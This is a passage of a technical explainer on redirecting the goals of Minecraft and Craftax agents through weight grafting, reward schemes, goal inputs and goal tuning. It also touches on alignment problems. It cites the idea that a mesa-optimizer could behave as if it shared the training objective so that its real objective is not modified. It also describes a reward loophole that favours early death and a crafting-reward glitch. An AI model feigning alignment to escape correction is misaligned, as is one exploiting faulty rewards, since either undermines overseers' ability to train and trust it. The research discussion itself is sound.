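A very simple reaction might be enough for some of the rewards. Craftax has separate actions for making a torch, making an arrow and placing a stone. An agent that tried the torch action more often would make more torches whenever it happened to be at a crafting table with wood and coal. A few weights near the network's output could produce this change, so it would help to know which layers the grafted weights belong to. Hunting and gathering are harder to explain this way, because the agent has to reach the right creature or material.

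Bush considers the results inconclusive but doubts that the weights evaluate actions by planning far ahead. He suspects that they encode immediate associations that activate under certain conditions, and that fine-tuning on coal may only strengthen habits that already help the agent get coal. He also found no common set of goal weights that he could redirect to any target. Each set was specific to a particular task, so it is unclear how the method could make the agent pursue a goal it had not learned in training. Bush adds that this might matter less for agents built on language models, which may have learned about almost any goal from their training text.

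Grafting also has limited practical use for retargeting, because the right weights can only be found by first fine-tuning a copy of the agent on the new goal, and that copy already pursues that goal. Grafting is more useful for finding out how much of the network has to change.

The returns can't distinguish between the two interpretations, because the original agent already makes pickaxes and weapons in normal play. A better test would give the agent just enough wood for either a torch or a sword that it would normally make first. If the graft makes the agent value torches, the agent should save the wood until it has coal. If the graft only makes the agent more likely to craft a torch when everything is ready, it will probably spend the wood on the sword as usual. Researchers could also reward something the agent never had reason to do, such as fencing in a cow with stones, and check whether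 changing so few weights is still enough.

### The formal definition of retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, define retargetability as a property of the training process rather than of the trained agent. The process takes a parameter $\theta$, such as a reward function, and produces a distribution over policies. In a given environment, this determines the probability $P(A \mid \theta)$ that the resulting agent's behavior falls in some set of trajectories $A$. The process is retargetable from $A$ to another set $B$ if there is a permutation $\phi$, a fixed way of rearranging $\theta$, such that for every $\theta$

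$$P(A \mid \theta) > P(B \mid \theta) \;\Longrightarrow\; P(A \mid \phi\cdot\theta) < P(B \mid \phi\cdot\theta).$$

For example, $A$ might be the games in which the agent goes for cows first and $B$ those in which it goes for coal first, while $\phi$ swaps the rewards for cows and coal. The process is retargetable from cows to coal if, whenever $A$ is more likely than $B$, swapping the rewards makes $B$ more likely than $A$. If the process produces agents that hunt cows first regardless of the reward, it is not retargetable in this way.

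Editing a trained agent differs from retargeting its training process, because the edit changes the finished policy directly and leaves the training process as it was. A training process can be retargetable even if every agent it produces acts only on reflexes and has no internal goal to overwrite. Bush's fine-tuning seems to be retargetable between the tasks he tried, although his probes found no stored goal.

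### Training VPT to explore and survive

Researchers in Algoverse, an AI research program, tried to redirect VPT with three reward schemes. In the first experiment, they started with the agent that OpenAI had trained to make a diamond pickaxe and rewarded it for exploring and staying alive. They also applied a drift penalty, as OpenAI had done.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Each step alive | 0.0002 |
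| Entering a new area of 4 by 4 blocks | 2 |
| Discovering a new biome, or type of landscape | 100 |
| Taking $x$ points of damage | $-2x$ |
| Dying | −300 |

Staying alive earns very little reward by itself. Ten minutes of play (12,000 steps) earns 2.4, only slightly more than entering one new area. The incentive to survive comes mainly from the penalty for dying, which cancels the reward for entering 150 new areas.

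The agent also died more often at night. If each death returns it to the morning, it gets little practice in the dark, when it most needs to learn, so the researchers started 70% of the games at night.

The researchers report that the agent learned to travel to unexplored places, avoid monsters, drowning and falls, and adjust to day and night. It was significantly better than the original agent at crossing terrain and at detecting and avoiding monsters. They did not have time to evaluate unintended behavior exhaustively.

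In one respect, this change is more ambitious than the Craftax grafts, because OpenAI's reward list for the diamond pickaxe included nothing for exploration or survival. But the agent could already run around, and someone walking through Minecraft enters a new 4-by-4 area about once a second. The agent therefore earned the new reward from the start, so training had plenty of successful behavior to strengthen.

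### A curriculum for an iron sword

The researchers said the second experiment should have been easier because an iron sword requires many of the same steps and materials as a diamond pickaxe. They divided the task into five phases and, in each one, rewarded the agent for obtaining different materials needed for the sword. The weights from one phase became the starting point for the next. The agent also lost 0.1 reward at every game tick (20 a second) and 50 if it died. The researchers made the rewards for items much larger than OpenAI's to override the agent's earlier training.

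The agent made no meaningful progress. The researchers varied the drift penalty, the learning rate and another training setting over several orders of magnitude. Each time, the agent either kept its original behavior or deteriorated into random wandering.

The researchers suggest that VPT contains a mesa-optimizer, an internal optimizer with its own objective. On this account, the mesa-optimizer was still pursuing goals from earlier training and overrode the new reward, so the agent kept imitating its old behavior. They also acknowledge that the agent was unlikely to discover the necessary steps by chance and that its lack of progress was not surprising given the limited scope of their experiments.

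### Simpler explanations for the failure

The agent may have failed because it almost never earned the new rewards. *Optimus-1* (2024), a paper on another Minecraft agent, counts 12 subgoals on the way to an iron sword. Making a reward larger doesn't help if the agent never receives it. Small rewards can work if they arrive often enough. Scientific American reports that Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its world to predict what will happen next, received 1 point for each of 12 steps towards a diamond, including making an iron pickaxe.

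The difficulty of the curriculum depends on which version of VPT the researchers started with, which they describe in two ways. When explaining their method, they say they used the "early game" weights, which came from imitating videos of newly started games. In their discussion, they say they started with the agent that OpenAI had already trained to make a diamond pickaxe.

If the failed attempt started with the early-game model, the agent had never learned to make iron tools reliably. OpenAI found that this model could initially obtain only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, and turning it into the diamond-pickaxe agent took a very long training run. That would be enough to explain why a much shorter attempt failed, without assuming that the agent had an inner objective.

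If the researchers started with the diamond-pickaxe agent, they used the same agent that learned to explore and survive in the first experiment. An internal optimizer strong enough to override a reward for an iron sword should also have overridden a reward for wandering across the landscape. This agent also already made iron pickaxes in most episodes, so it should have collected many of the materials for a sword from the beginning. The reported lack of progress therefore suggests that the researchers used the early-game model.

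The amount of training was also very small. The paper reports 10,000 ticks per phase, with ten games running at once. If this means 10,000 ticks in each game, the five phases add up to 500,000 ticks, or about seven hours of play. By comparison, Jucys and colleagues put VPT's original reinforcement learning at over 230,000 hours. If 10,000 ticks was only the length of one episode, the training would have been longer, but it would have taken an enormous number of episodes to come close to that total.

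The penalties may have made things worse. Suppose the team used OpenAI's discount factor of 0.999. An agent that keeps playing without earning anything then has an expected return of about

$$-\frac{0.1}{1-0.999} = -100.$$

The penalty for dying immediately is only 50, and a small repeated penalty can easily add up to more than that. If death ends the episode, an agent that can't get the item scores better by dying as soon as possible. The researchers had intended the scheme to leave no incentive for anything except the current subtask. There is no sign that the agent discovered this loophole.

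Both of the agent's failures are also what one would expect from the drift penalty. When the penalty is strong, the training objective itself rewards the agent for behaving as it did before, so we need not suppose it has a separate objective of imitating itself. When the penalty is weak and the agent earns no item rewards, it loses the same 0.1 reward per tick for almost any course of action. The updates are then mostly noise, which gradually destroys the agent's skills. Baker and colleagues encountered the same trade-off when they trained VPT. A high penalty prevented the agent from learning the new task, and a low one failed to protect its old skills.

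Random wandering is especially hard to reconcile with an inner optimizer, because an agent still pursuing an old goal should have pursued it competently.

The theory of mesa-optimizers doesn't clearly predict resistance either. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) considers a mesa-optimizer that understands that training will modify it if it scores poorly. Such a system would have a reason to behave as if it shared the training objective, because scoring well would protect its real objective from change. A mesa-optimizer that didn't understand its training would have no reason to resist it.

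An agent can also retain old preferences without containing an optimizer, as Brown and Young's maze agents did when they switched to a new goal. What looks like resistance may also come from a faulty reward. Dharna and colleagues describe a glitch that let VPT collect the reward for a crafting table without producing a usable one or spending the materials. VPT's researchers suspected that this was the main reason fine-tuning directly from the imitation-trained model failed to achieve even the prerequisites for a pickaxe. The published version of that training got as far as furnaces, so the glitch presumably affected other runs. Someone who saw only the lack of progress might have concluded that the agent was still pursuing an old goal.

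Agents trained on human play can learn to pursue a new target if they are able to reach it. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024) describes an agent in another video game that learned to go consistently to one chosen jumppad, a platform that launches the player into the air. The reward came from a network trained on comparisons between examples of the agent's play, and as few as 100 comparisons were enough. The agent still needed most of the 600 training updates, which took more than a day. It learned faster when the researchers first trained it to imitate the best 20% of its own attempts.

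### Collecting items without learning to survive

In the third experiment, the Algoverse researchers tested whether an agent would learn to survive as a means to another goal. They started with the diamond-pickaxe agent and rewarded it only for collecting items. Common items such as wood, dirt and sand earned 1 point each; coal, iron ore and planks earned 5; and rarer materials earned 25. Survival is an instrumental goal in this setup because an agent that lives longer can collect more.

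The agent collected both common and rare materials effectively, but it did not learn to eat or build shelters, and it consistently died when it faced hunger or the dangers of the night. The researchers conclude that some complex behaviors may be practically impossible to learn by standard reinforcement learning without demonstrations or carefully structured rewards. They also suggest that training VPT for the diamond pickaxe had made its behavior too narrow to adapt.

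The second explanation is plausible. VPT's reinforcement learning episodes lasted 12,000 ticks. A new Minecraft world starts in the morning and night begins at about tick 13,000, so every episode ended just before dark. The agent had no chance to learn to survive the night during this training, and any skills it had picked up from videos may have faded.

Discounting adds to the difficulty. With a factor of 0.999, a reward five minutes (6,000 steps) away counts for only about 0.25% of its value, so even a rare item worth 25 points would add 0.06 to the return. Training would hardly reinforce eating now to prevent starvation several minutes later. The first experiment gave a much clearer signal, because the agent lost points as soon as it was hurt and 300 more when it died.

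This result is also relevant to Turner and Tadepalli's main argument that retargetable training tends to produce agents that stay alive and keep their options open. They prove that if a process is retargetable from $A$ to $B$, at least as many rearrangements of any given parameter favor $B$ as favor $A$. A living agent can reach more outcomes than a dead one, so most reward functions should favor survival. But the proof assumes that changing the reward can redirect training. If the agent never learns to survive the night during training, the training process isn't retargetable towards outcomes that depend on doing so, and the theorem doesn't apply.

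Researchers could test the explanations for the iron-sword failure by giving the agent two iron ingots and a stick and starting it next to a crafting table, one step away from the reward. If it soon learned to make the sword, the original problem was probably exploration. If it made the sword fairly often and received the reward each time, but still didn't become more likely to make it, even without a drift penalty, that would be evidence of resistance. Showing that an optimizer was responsible would require looking inside the network, as researchers did with the Sokoban agent.

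## Agents built with a separate place for the goal

The methods described so far try to redirect agents that weren't designed to be redirected. Another option is to give the agent a goal input from the start. The result is a goal-conditioned policy, $\pi(a \mid o, g)$, which chooses an action $a$ based on its observations $o$ and a description $g$ of the goal. The designers know where the goal enters the network, so they don't have to search for it. But they don't know how much the agent's behavior will depend on it, and in several Minecraft agents the goal input had surprisingly little effect.

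### From an instruction to keypresses

*STEVE-1*, by Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, adds a goal input to VPT. The main obstacle was that recordings of Minecraft show what players did but not what they were trying to do. Paying people to label the players' goals would have been expensive, so the researchers used outcomes as labels instead.

1. They started with MineCLIP, an existing model that turns 16 frames of video (0.8 seconds) into a list of numbers called an embedding. It also turns text into embeddings, and it learned to match Minecraft videos with their transcripts.
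2. They picked random moments in recordings of play. For the stretch leading up to each moment, they set the goal to the embedding of the 16 frames that ended there. If a log breaks at that moment, "a log breaking" becomes the goal of everything the player did on the way to it. This technique is known as hindsight relabeling.
3. They fine-tuned VPT to predict the player's actions from the frames and this goal.

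The recordings came to 54 million frames, or about a month of play. OpenAI's paid players produced 39 million of them, and VPT agents produced the rest. To add variety to the agents' play, the researchers switched between versions of VPT at random, wiped the agent's memory and turned it to face new directions.

The goal enters the network at a single point. VPT's image-processing part turns each frame into activations $x_t$, and STEVE-1 changes them to

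$$x_t + Wz + b,$$

where $z$ is the goal embedding, and training sets $W$ and $b$. This is the same operation as adding a steering vector. Bush's steering vectors failed on a Craftax agent that had never encountered such an addition, whereas STEVE-1's training adjusted the rest of the network to respond to it.

When someone types "chop a tree", MineCLIP turns the words into a text embedding. The policy learned from video embeddings, so a second model, called the prior, converts the text embedding into one that a clip of tree-chopping might have. The policy adds the corresponding vector to its activations at every frame, and the agent looks for a tree and starts hitting it. The goal stays in place until the person types something else. The researchers trained the prior on just 2,000 hand-labeled clips, less than half an hour of play, plus automatically matched examples. A person can also skip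 the prior and supply a video clip as the goal.

### Amplifying the goal

Even after this training, the agent often ignored its instruction and did what VPT would have done anyway. Baker and colleagues had seen the same thing in a version of VPT that took text. One likely reason is that the goal seldom helps to predict the next action, so training does little to make the agent use it. If a player is halfway through chopping a tree, the next keypress can be predicted from the frame alone, much as the Craftax agent's next item could be predicted from its inventory.

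Lifshitz and colleagues dealt with this by borrowing a trick from image generators called classifier-free guidance. During training, they removed the goal 10% of the time, so the network also learned to act without one. During play, it computes the scores for each action both with and without the goal, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\text{scores} = (1+\lambda)\,f(o, z) - \lambda\,f(o).$$

For example, suppose that without a goal the agent is equally likely to attack a tree or walk past it, and the goal "chop a tree" raises the probability of attacking to only 60%. Setting $\lambda = 6$ raises that probability to 94%.

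The agent did best with $\lambda$ between 5 and 7, collecting 15 times as much wood and 7.5 times as much dirt as without guidance. Fine-tuning alone had evidently taught the policy to respond only weakly to the goal.

### What STEVE-1 could do in 2023

Given a suitable instruction, STEVE-1 collected 75 times as much dirt, 22 times as many seeds and 4.9 times as much wood as the VPT agent, which has no goal input. It also traveled 4.3 times as far. The gain for wood is probably smaller because VPT chops trees without being told to. Lifshitz and colleagues report that STEVE-1 reliably completed 12 of 13 early-game tasks. Eleven of the 13 were tasks that a player can finish within two and a half minutes, such as digging a hole.

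Tasks with prerequisites were much harder. When the researchers asked directly for planks or a tower, the agent almost never succeeded. When they asked for logs and then for planks, it succeeded 70% of the time, and asking for dirt and then for a tower worked 50% of the time. In these cases, the person had to supply the instrumental goal. With enough training data, the agent began to gather logs when told to build a tower, but the researchers suspect it did so because the video they used as the instruction showed a tower made of logs.

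The wording of the instruction also affected the results. The agent collected an average of 9.2 blocks when told to "get dirt" and 26.7 when told to "get dirt, dig hole, dig dirt, gather a ton of dirt, collect dirt", though a person would take both instructions to mean the same thing.

Lifshitz and colleagues also compared starting points for the fine-tuning. An agent that started from random weights never learned to find and chop down trees. The best starting point was a VPT model that had already been through reinforcement learning. The Algoverse researchers suspected that such training had made VPT too narrow to adapt, but here it was no obstacle to learning to follow instructions. (The diamond-pickaxe agent they used was a different version, so the two findings don't contradict each other directly.)

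### A video as the instruction

STEVE-1's goals each describe less than a second of video, which can show a finished house but not how to build one. In *GROOT*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built an agent that takes a longer reference video as its instruction. A video encoder turns the clip into goal embeddings, and the policy learns to reproduce the clip's actions from those embeddings and the frames so far. The policy can use the embeddings in each of its transformer blocks, which lets it compare its progress with the instruction.

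An encoder trained this way could fill the embeddings with incidental details, such as the shape of the terrain. To discourage this, the researchers added a Kullback-Leibler penalty that keeps the embeddings close to what a second encoder infers from only the earlier part of the clip. With the penalty, the agent collected about 1.5 times as much wood and twice as much seagrass, but its use of a bow changed little.

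Longer instructions helped in mining for diamonds, which lie in a narrow range of depths. A player should dig down to that range and then tunnel sideways. Given one clip of each behavior, GROOT held its depth for long periods and found diamonds in 4 of 25 runs. STEVE-1 kept sinking until it got stuck in bedrock, which players can't break, and found none in 25 runs. Four successes are too few for a precise comparison, but clearly only GROOT's instructions could convey that the agent should hold its depth.

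In a wider comparison, people judged videos of the agents attempting 30 tasks. GROOT's Elo rating was 150 points above that of the best version of STEVE-1, which corresponds to winning about 70% of comparisons, though STEVE-1 was better at crafting. When given a clip of tree-chopping joined to a clip of hunting, GROOT did both, about 60% as effectively as with a single-task clip.

However, a clip shows much more than the goal its maker has in mind. Cai and colleagues found that GROOT was quite sensitive to the choice of reference video, and they suggest that its embeddings don't fully match what people take a video to mean. A clip of someone chopping an oak beside a river may mean "get wood", "get oak" or "work near water", an ambiguity similar to the one in CoinRun.

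### Measuring obedience

An agent that chops every tree it meets will score well when told to chop trees. To find out whether the goal input matters, researchers also have to count what else the agent does. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Open-World Multi-Task Control Through Goal-Aware Representation Learning and Adaptive Horizon Prediction*, use a measure called precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{times the agent achieves the specified goal}}{\text{times it achieves any of the goals}}.$$

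Researchers let VPT play, kept the episodes in which it happened to achieve one of their goals, and trained goal-conditioned agents on those episodes by behavioral cloning. The four goals in the Plains landscape were harvesting oak wood, hunting sheep, hunting cows and hunting pigs. All four can arise in the same scenery, so the agent can't tell from the view which one to pursue.

An agent that ignores its instructions should have an average precision of about 25% in this test, whatever it prefers to do. Suppose 70% of its achievements are wood and 10% are each kind of animal. Its precision is then 70% when the instruction is wood and 10% for each of the others, which averages 25%. The agents in Plains scored as follows:

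| Agent | Success rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning, three versions | 22–25% | 22–23% |
| Ordinary image processing, with horizon prediction | 31% | 22% |
| Goal-sensitive image processing only | 32% | 43% |
| Both additions | 55% | 70% |
| Both additions, goal input removed | 25% | 26% |

The ordinary agents followed goals no better than an agent with no goal input. A success rate on one task would not have shown this, because the agent without a goal input still harvested wood in 44% of episodes. It succeeded with pigs in only 11%, probably because trees are more common than animals.

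The goal-sensitive design combines the goal with the visual features while the network is still processing the image, whereas STEVE-1 adds the goal afterwards. Horizon prediction estimates how many steps remain before the agent reaches the goal, then gives the policy a slightly smaller number, which seems to make the agent hurry. The agent's ability to follow goals probably came mainly from the goal-sensitive design, since precision stayed at chance with horizon prediction alone. But the two together worked far better than either one alone.

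Getting agents to follow instructions was harder when there were more goals. In the Forest landscape, which had 13, an agent that ignored the instruction would have a precision of about 8%. Ordinary cloning reached 13% to 14% and the full design 29%, so most of the goals that even the best agent completed were not the ones it had been told to pursue.

The researchers also tested an agent trained in Plains on hunting in a flat world. Its precision was 83%, compared with 49% for an agent trained in the flat world, although the second agent succeeded slightly more often. The flat world contained wolves and other animals that the Plains agent had never learned to hunt. The Plains agent may have kept to its goal better simply because there were fewer other animals it had learned to pursue.

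Lifshitz and colleagues ran a related check on STEVE-1. They gave it 11 goals and compared each resulting game with all 11 goals. For nine of the goals, the matching instruction produced the closest game. In the other two cases, the agent mixed up near-synonyms, confusing digging with getting dirt and swimming with going underwater. The input therefore changes STEVE-1's behavior in the right direction, but the check doesn't measure how much unrequested activity remains.

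### Tuning the goal and leaving the policy alone

Since performance depends so much on wording, there may be a better goal vector than any sentence or clip produces. Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Goal Tuning*, search for one directly. They leave all the policy's weights unchanged and adjust only the goal, which consists of 512 numbers. For comparison, fine-tuning the whole GROOT policy changes 86 million. The method works as follows:

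1. Turn an initial instruction into a goal vector, $g_{\text{ref}}$.
2. Let the agent play with this goal. Collect 180 of the best trajectories and 180 of the worst, judged by the game's reward or by people, and pair them up.
3. Starting from $g = g_{\text{ref}}$, adjust $g$ to reduce the average over pairs of

$$-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \sum_t \log\frac{\pi(a_t^w \mid s_t^w, g)}{\pi(a_t^w \mid s_t^w, g_{\text{ref}})} - \sum_t \log\frac{\pi(a_t^l \mid s_t^l, g)}{\pi(a_t^l \mid s_t^l, g_{\text{ref}})}.$$

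4. Use the result as the new reference and repeat. Performance kept improving for up to three rounds.

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situation and action at time $t$, $w$ marks the preferred trajectory and $l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the maze preference scores. $\Delta$ grows when the new goal raises the probability of the preferred actions relative to the rejected ones. It starts at zero, so the penalty starts at $\log 2$, or 0.69. With the researchers' $\beta$ of 0.6, a $\Delta$ of 2 reduces the penalty to 0.26. The same objective is common in training language models, where it usually adjusts the weights.

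Tuning the goal only to imitate the good trajectories lowered GROOT's success at mining obsidian from 42.0% to 18.2%. The full objective, which also uses the rejected trajectories, raised it from 42.0% to 57.2%.

They tested the method on 17 Minecraft tasks. The changed settings differed in things such as the world, the landscape, the agent's tools or the position of objects. The medians below exclude tasks where the original success rate was zero, because the relative gain is undefined for those tasks.

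| Policy | Setting | Average relative gain | Median relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GROOT | Familiar | 72.0% | 34% |
| GROOT | Changed | 73.8% | 21% |
| STEVE-1 | Familiar | 81.6% | 30% |
| STEVE-1 | Changed | 36.9% | 33% |

Large percentage gains on tasks that the agents could barely do raise the averages a lot. For example, one of GROOT's success rates rose from 1.2% to 7.4%, a gain of 517%. The medians give a better idea of a typical improvement, and they are still substantial for a change to 512 numbers.

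Zhao and colleagues also compared goal tuning with fine-tuning the whole policy on the same preferences. Two of the six tasks show the general pattern:

| GROOT's success rate | Original | Whole policy tuned | Goal tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsidian, familiar setting | 42.0% | 62.2% | 57.2% |
| Obsidian, changed setting | 4.2% | 6.0% | 8.2% |
| Pumpkin task, familiar setting | 48.3% | 58.4% | 57.8% |
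| Pumpkin task, changed setting | 16.6% | 22.2% | 25.8% |

In the changed settings, goal tuning did better than full fine-tuning on all six tasks, by 13.4% on average. The researchers explain that fine-tuning many weights on a few hundred trajectories makes the policy memorize details of the training worlds and often damages generalization. In this comparison, though, the fully tuned policy still beat the original in every changed setting. LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the weights, did better than goal tuning on two of the six tasks in changed settings.

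Like weight grafting in Craftax, goal tuning shows that a small change can have a large effect on behavior. In goal tuning, the designers chose in advance where to make that change. But the goal tuning experiments mostly made an agent better at something it was already trying to do. They also measured success at the requested task, not precision, so they don't show whether the agent did fewer unrequested things.

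STEVE-1's success rate on two tasks was 0% both before and after tuning. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the policy must already succeed occasionally, since otherwise there are no successful trajectories to prefer. The attempt to train VPT to make an iron sword probably ran into the same problem.

### Keeping the task out of the world model

In STEVE-1 and GROOT, a single policy contains both the agent's knowledge of Minecraft and its responses to goals. Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap introduce in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, separates the two further. Like the earlier Dreamer, it learns a world model. Its training has three phases.

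1. A transformer learns to predict Minecraft video from earlier frames and actions, without any task.
2. The researchers insert extra inputs, called agent tokens, that tell the transformer which task is current. Small networks called heads read the results and learn to predict the recorded player's actions and rewards.
3. The agent practices inside the world model's predictions. The reward head scores this imagined play, and reinforcement learning improves the policy head. The transformer no longer changes.

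The agent tokens, which carry information about the task, can draw on the images and actions, but the world model's predictions can't draw on the agent tokens. The task can therefore affect the predicted future only through the agent's actions. Without this restriction, if recordings labeled "mine diamonds" usually ended with a diamond, the world model might predict diamonds at the end of any tunnel, and an agent practicing inside it would learn that it doesn't matter where it digs.

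The reward and policy heads are not completely separate from the world model, because all three use the same transformer, and the second phase trains it on all three jobs. Even so, the design suggests that researchers could retarget an agent by training a reward head for a new task and letting the agent practice again in the same world model, without playing any Minecraft. They would still need recordings with rewards for the new task.

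Replacing the reward head in a finished agent would not immediately change its behavior, because the policy head chooses actions without using the reward head's output. The agent would keep pursuing its old tasks until it was trained on the new rewards. Dreamer 4 uses its world model to train the policy, whereas Wentworth's proposal requires the agent to plan with its world model during play. The third phase of training also penalizes the policy for departing from a frozen copy of the imitation-trained policy, as VPT's drift penalty did, so a target far from anything in the recordings would be harder to teach.

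This approach works best if most of what the agent learns is independent of the reward. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) provides some evidence that this is true of the previous version, Dreamer 3. It blocked different learning signals from shaping the network's internal representations and found that the agent relied mainly on learning to reconstruct its observations, and much less on predicting rewards and values.

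Dreamer 4 can handle long tasks. Hafner and colleagues report that it was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft by learning only from recordings.

### Giving instructions to a language model

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), a Google DeepMind report, describes an agent that takes its goal from ordinary language. The team fine-tuned Gemini Flash-Lite, a language model that also accepts images, to play three-dimensional games. The model's prompt contains the instruction, recent frames and earlier exchanges. The model outputs text, which a program converts into keypresses and mouse movements. The model can also produce dialogue and written reasoning.

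Most of the gameplay data came from people, with instructions attached to their recorded actions. The team mixed in ordinary language-model training data, which they found crucial for keeping the model's ability to reason and converse. The training games did not include Minecraft, and the team used 50 tasks in it to test whether the model's general knowledge of the game, from its original training, would help it play. They report that SIMA 2 comes much closer to human performance than SIMA 1, which could follow only short, direct instructions.

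A language model could supply the steps that STEVE-1 needed from a person. If asked for planks, it can work out that the agent needs logs. This allows a much wider range of goals than a list of tasks or a collection of clips.

But SIMA 2 has no separate goal module. The goal arrives through a known input, and the same network interprets it and chooses the keypresses. If the agent goes after the wrong thing, it may have misunderstood the instruction, or understood it and pursued something else. Its written reasoning might help distinguish these cases if that reasoning influences its actions. Researchers could test whether it does by editing the text, for example changing "I need coal" to "I need iron", and seeing where the agent goes.

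SIMA 2 can also practice in a new game without human demonstrations. One Gemini model sets tasks, SIMA 2 attempts them and another model scores the results. SIMA 2 learns from these scores, so scoring mistakes could teach it an unintended goal, as the faulty check for the oracle did in NetHack.

### Behavior that the goal input doesn't control

A goal-conditioned policy has one behavior for each value of $g$, and changing $g$ only selects among them. If no goal vector makes the agent smelt iron, someone has to change the weights to add that behavior. Likewise, if the agent has a habit under every goal, changing the goal won't remove it.

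The guidance formula in STEVE-1 makes this easy to see. Where the goal has no effect on the scores, $f(o,z)$ equals $f(o)$, and

$$(1+\lambda)f(o) - \lambda f(o) = f(o)$$

for any $\lambda$. Guidance amplifies the behavior that depends on the goal and leaves everything else as it was. This may be why the 140 fine-tuned versions of VPT could all follow instructions and still differ so much in how often they killed villagers.

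STEVE-1's training also makes some goals hard to express. Its goals come from short clips of things that happened, and a clip of a player sparing a villager looks much like any other clip of a villager. So an instruction such as "get wood without hurting anyone" may produce nearly the same goal vector as "get wood".

Preference Goal Tuning could test whether the input can control such a habit. Researchers could prefer trajectories in which the agent gets wood and leaves the villager alone, reject those in which it kills the villager, and tune the goal vector for several of the 140 agents. If the killings stopped and the agents still collected wood, the input could control the habit, and the ordinary instruction had only failed to rule it out. If no goal vector achieved both, the researchers could fine-tune the weights on the same trajectories to find out whether the agent could learn the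 distinction.
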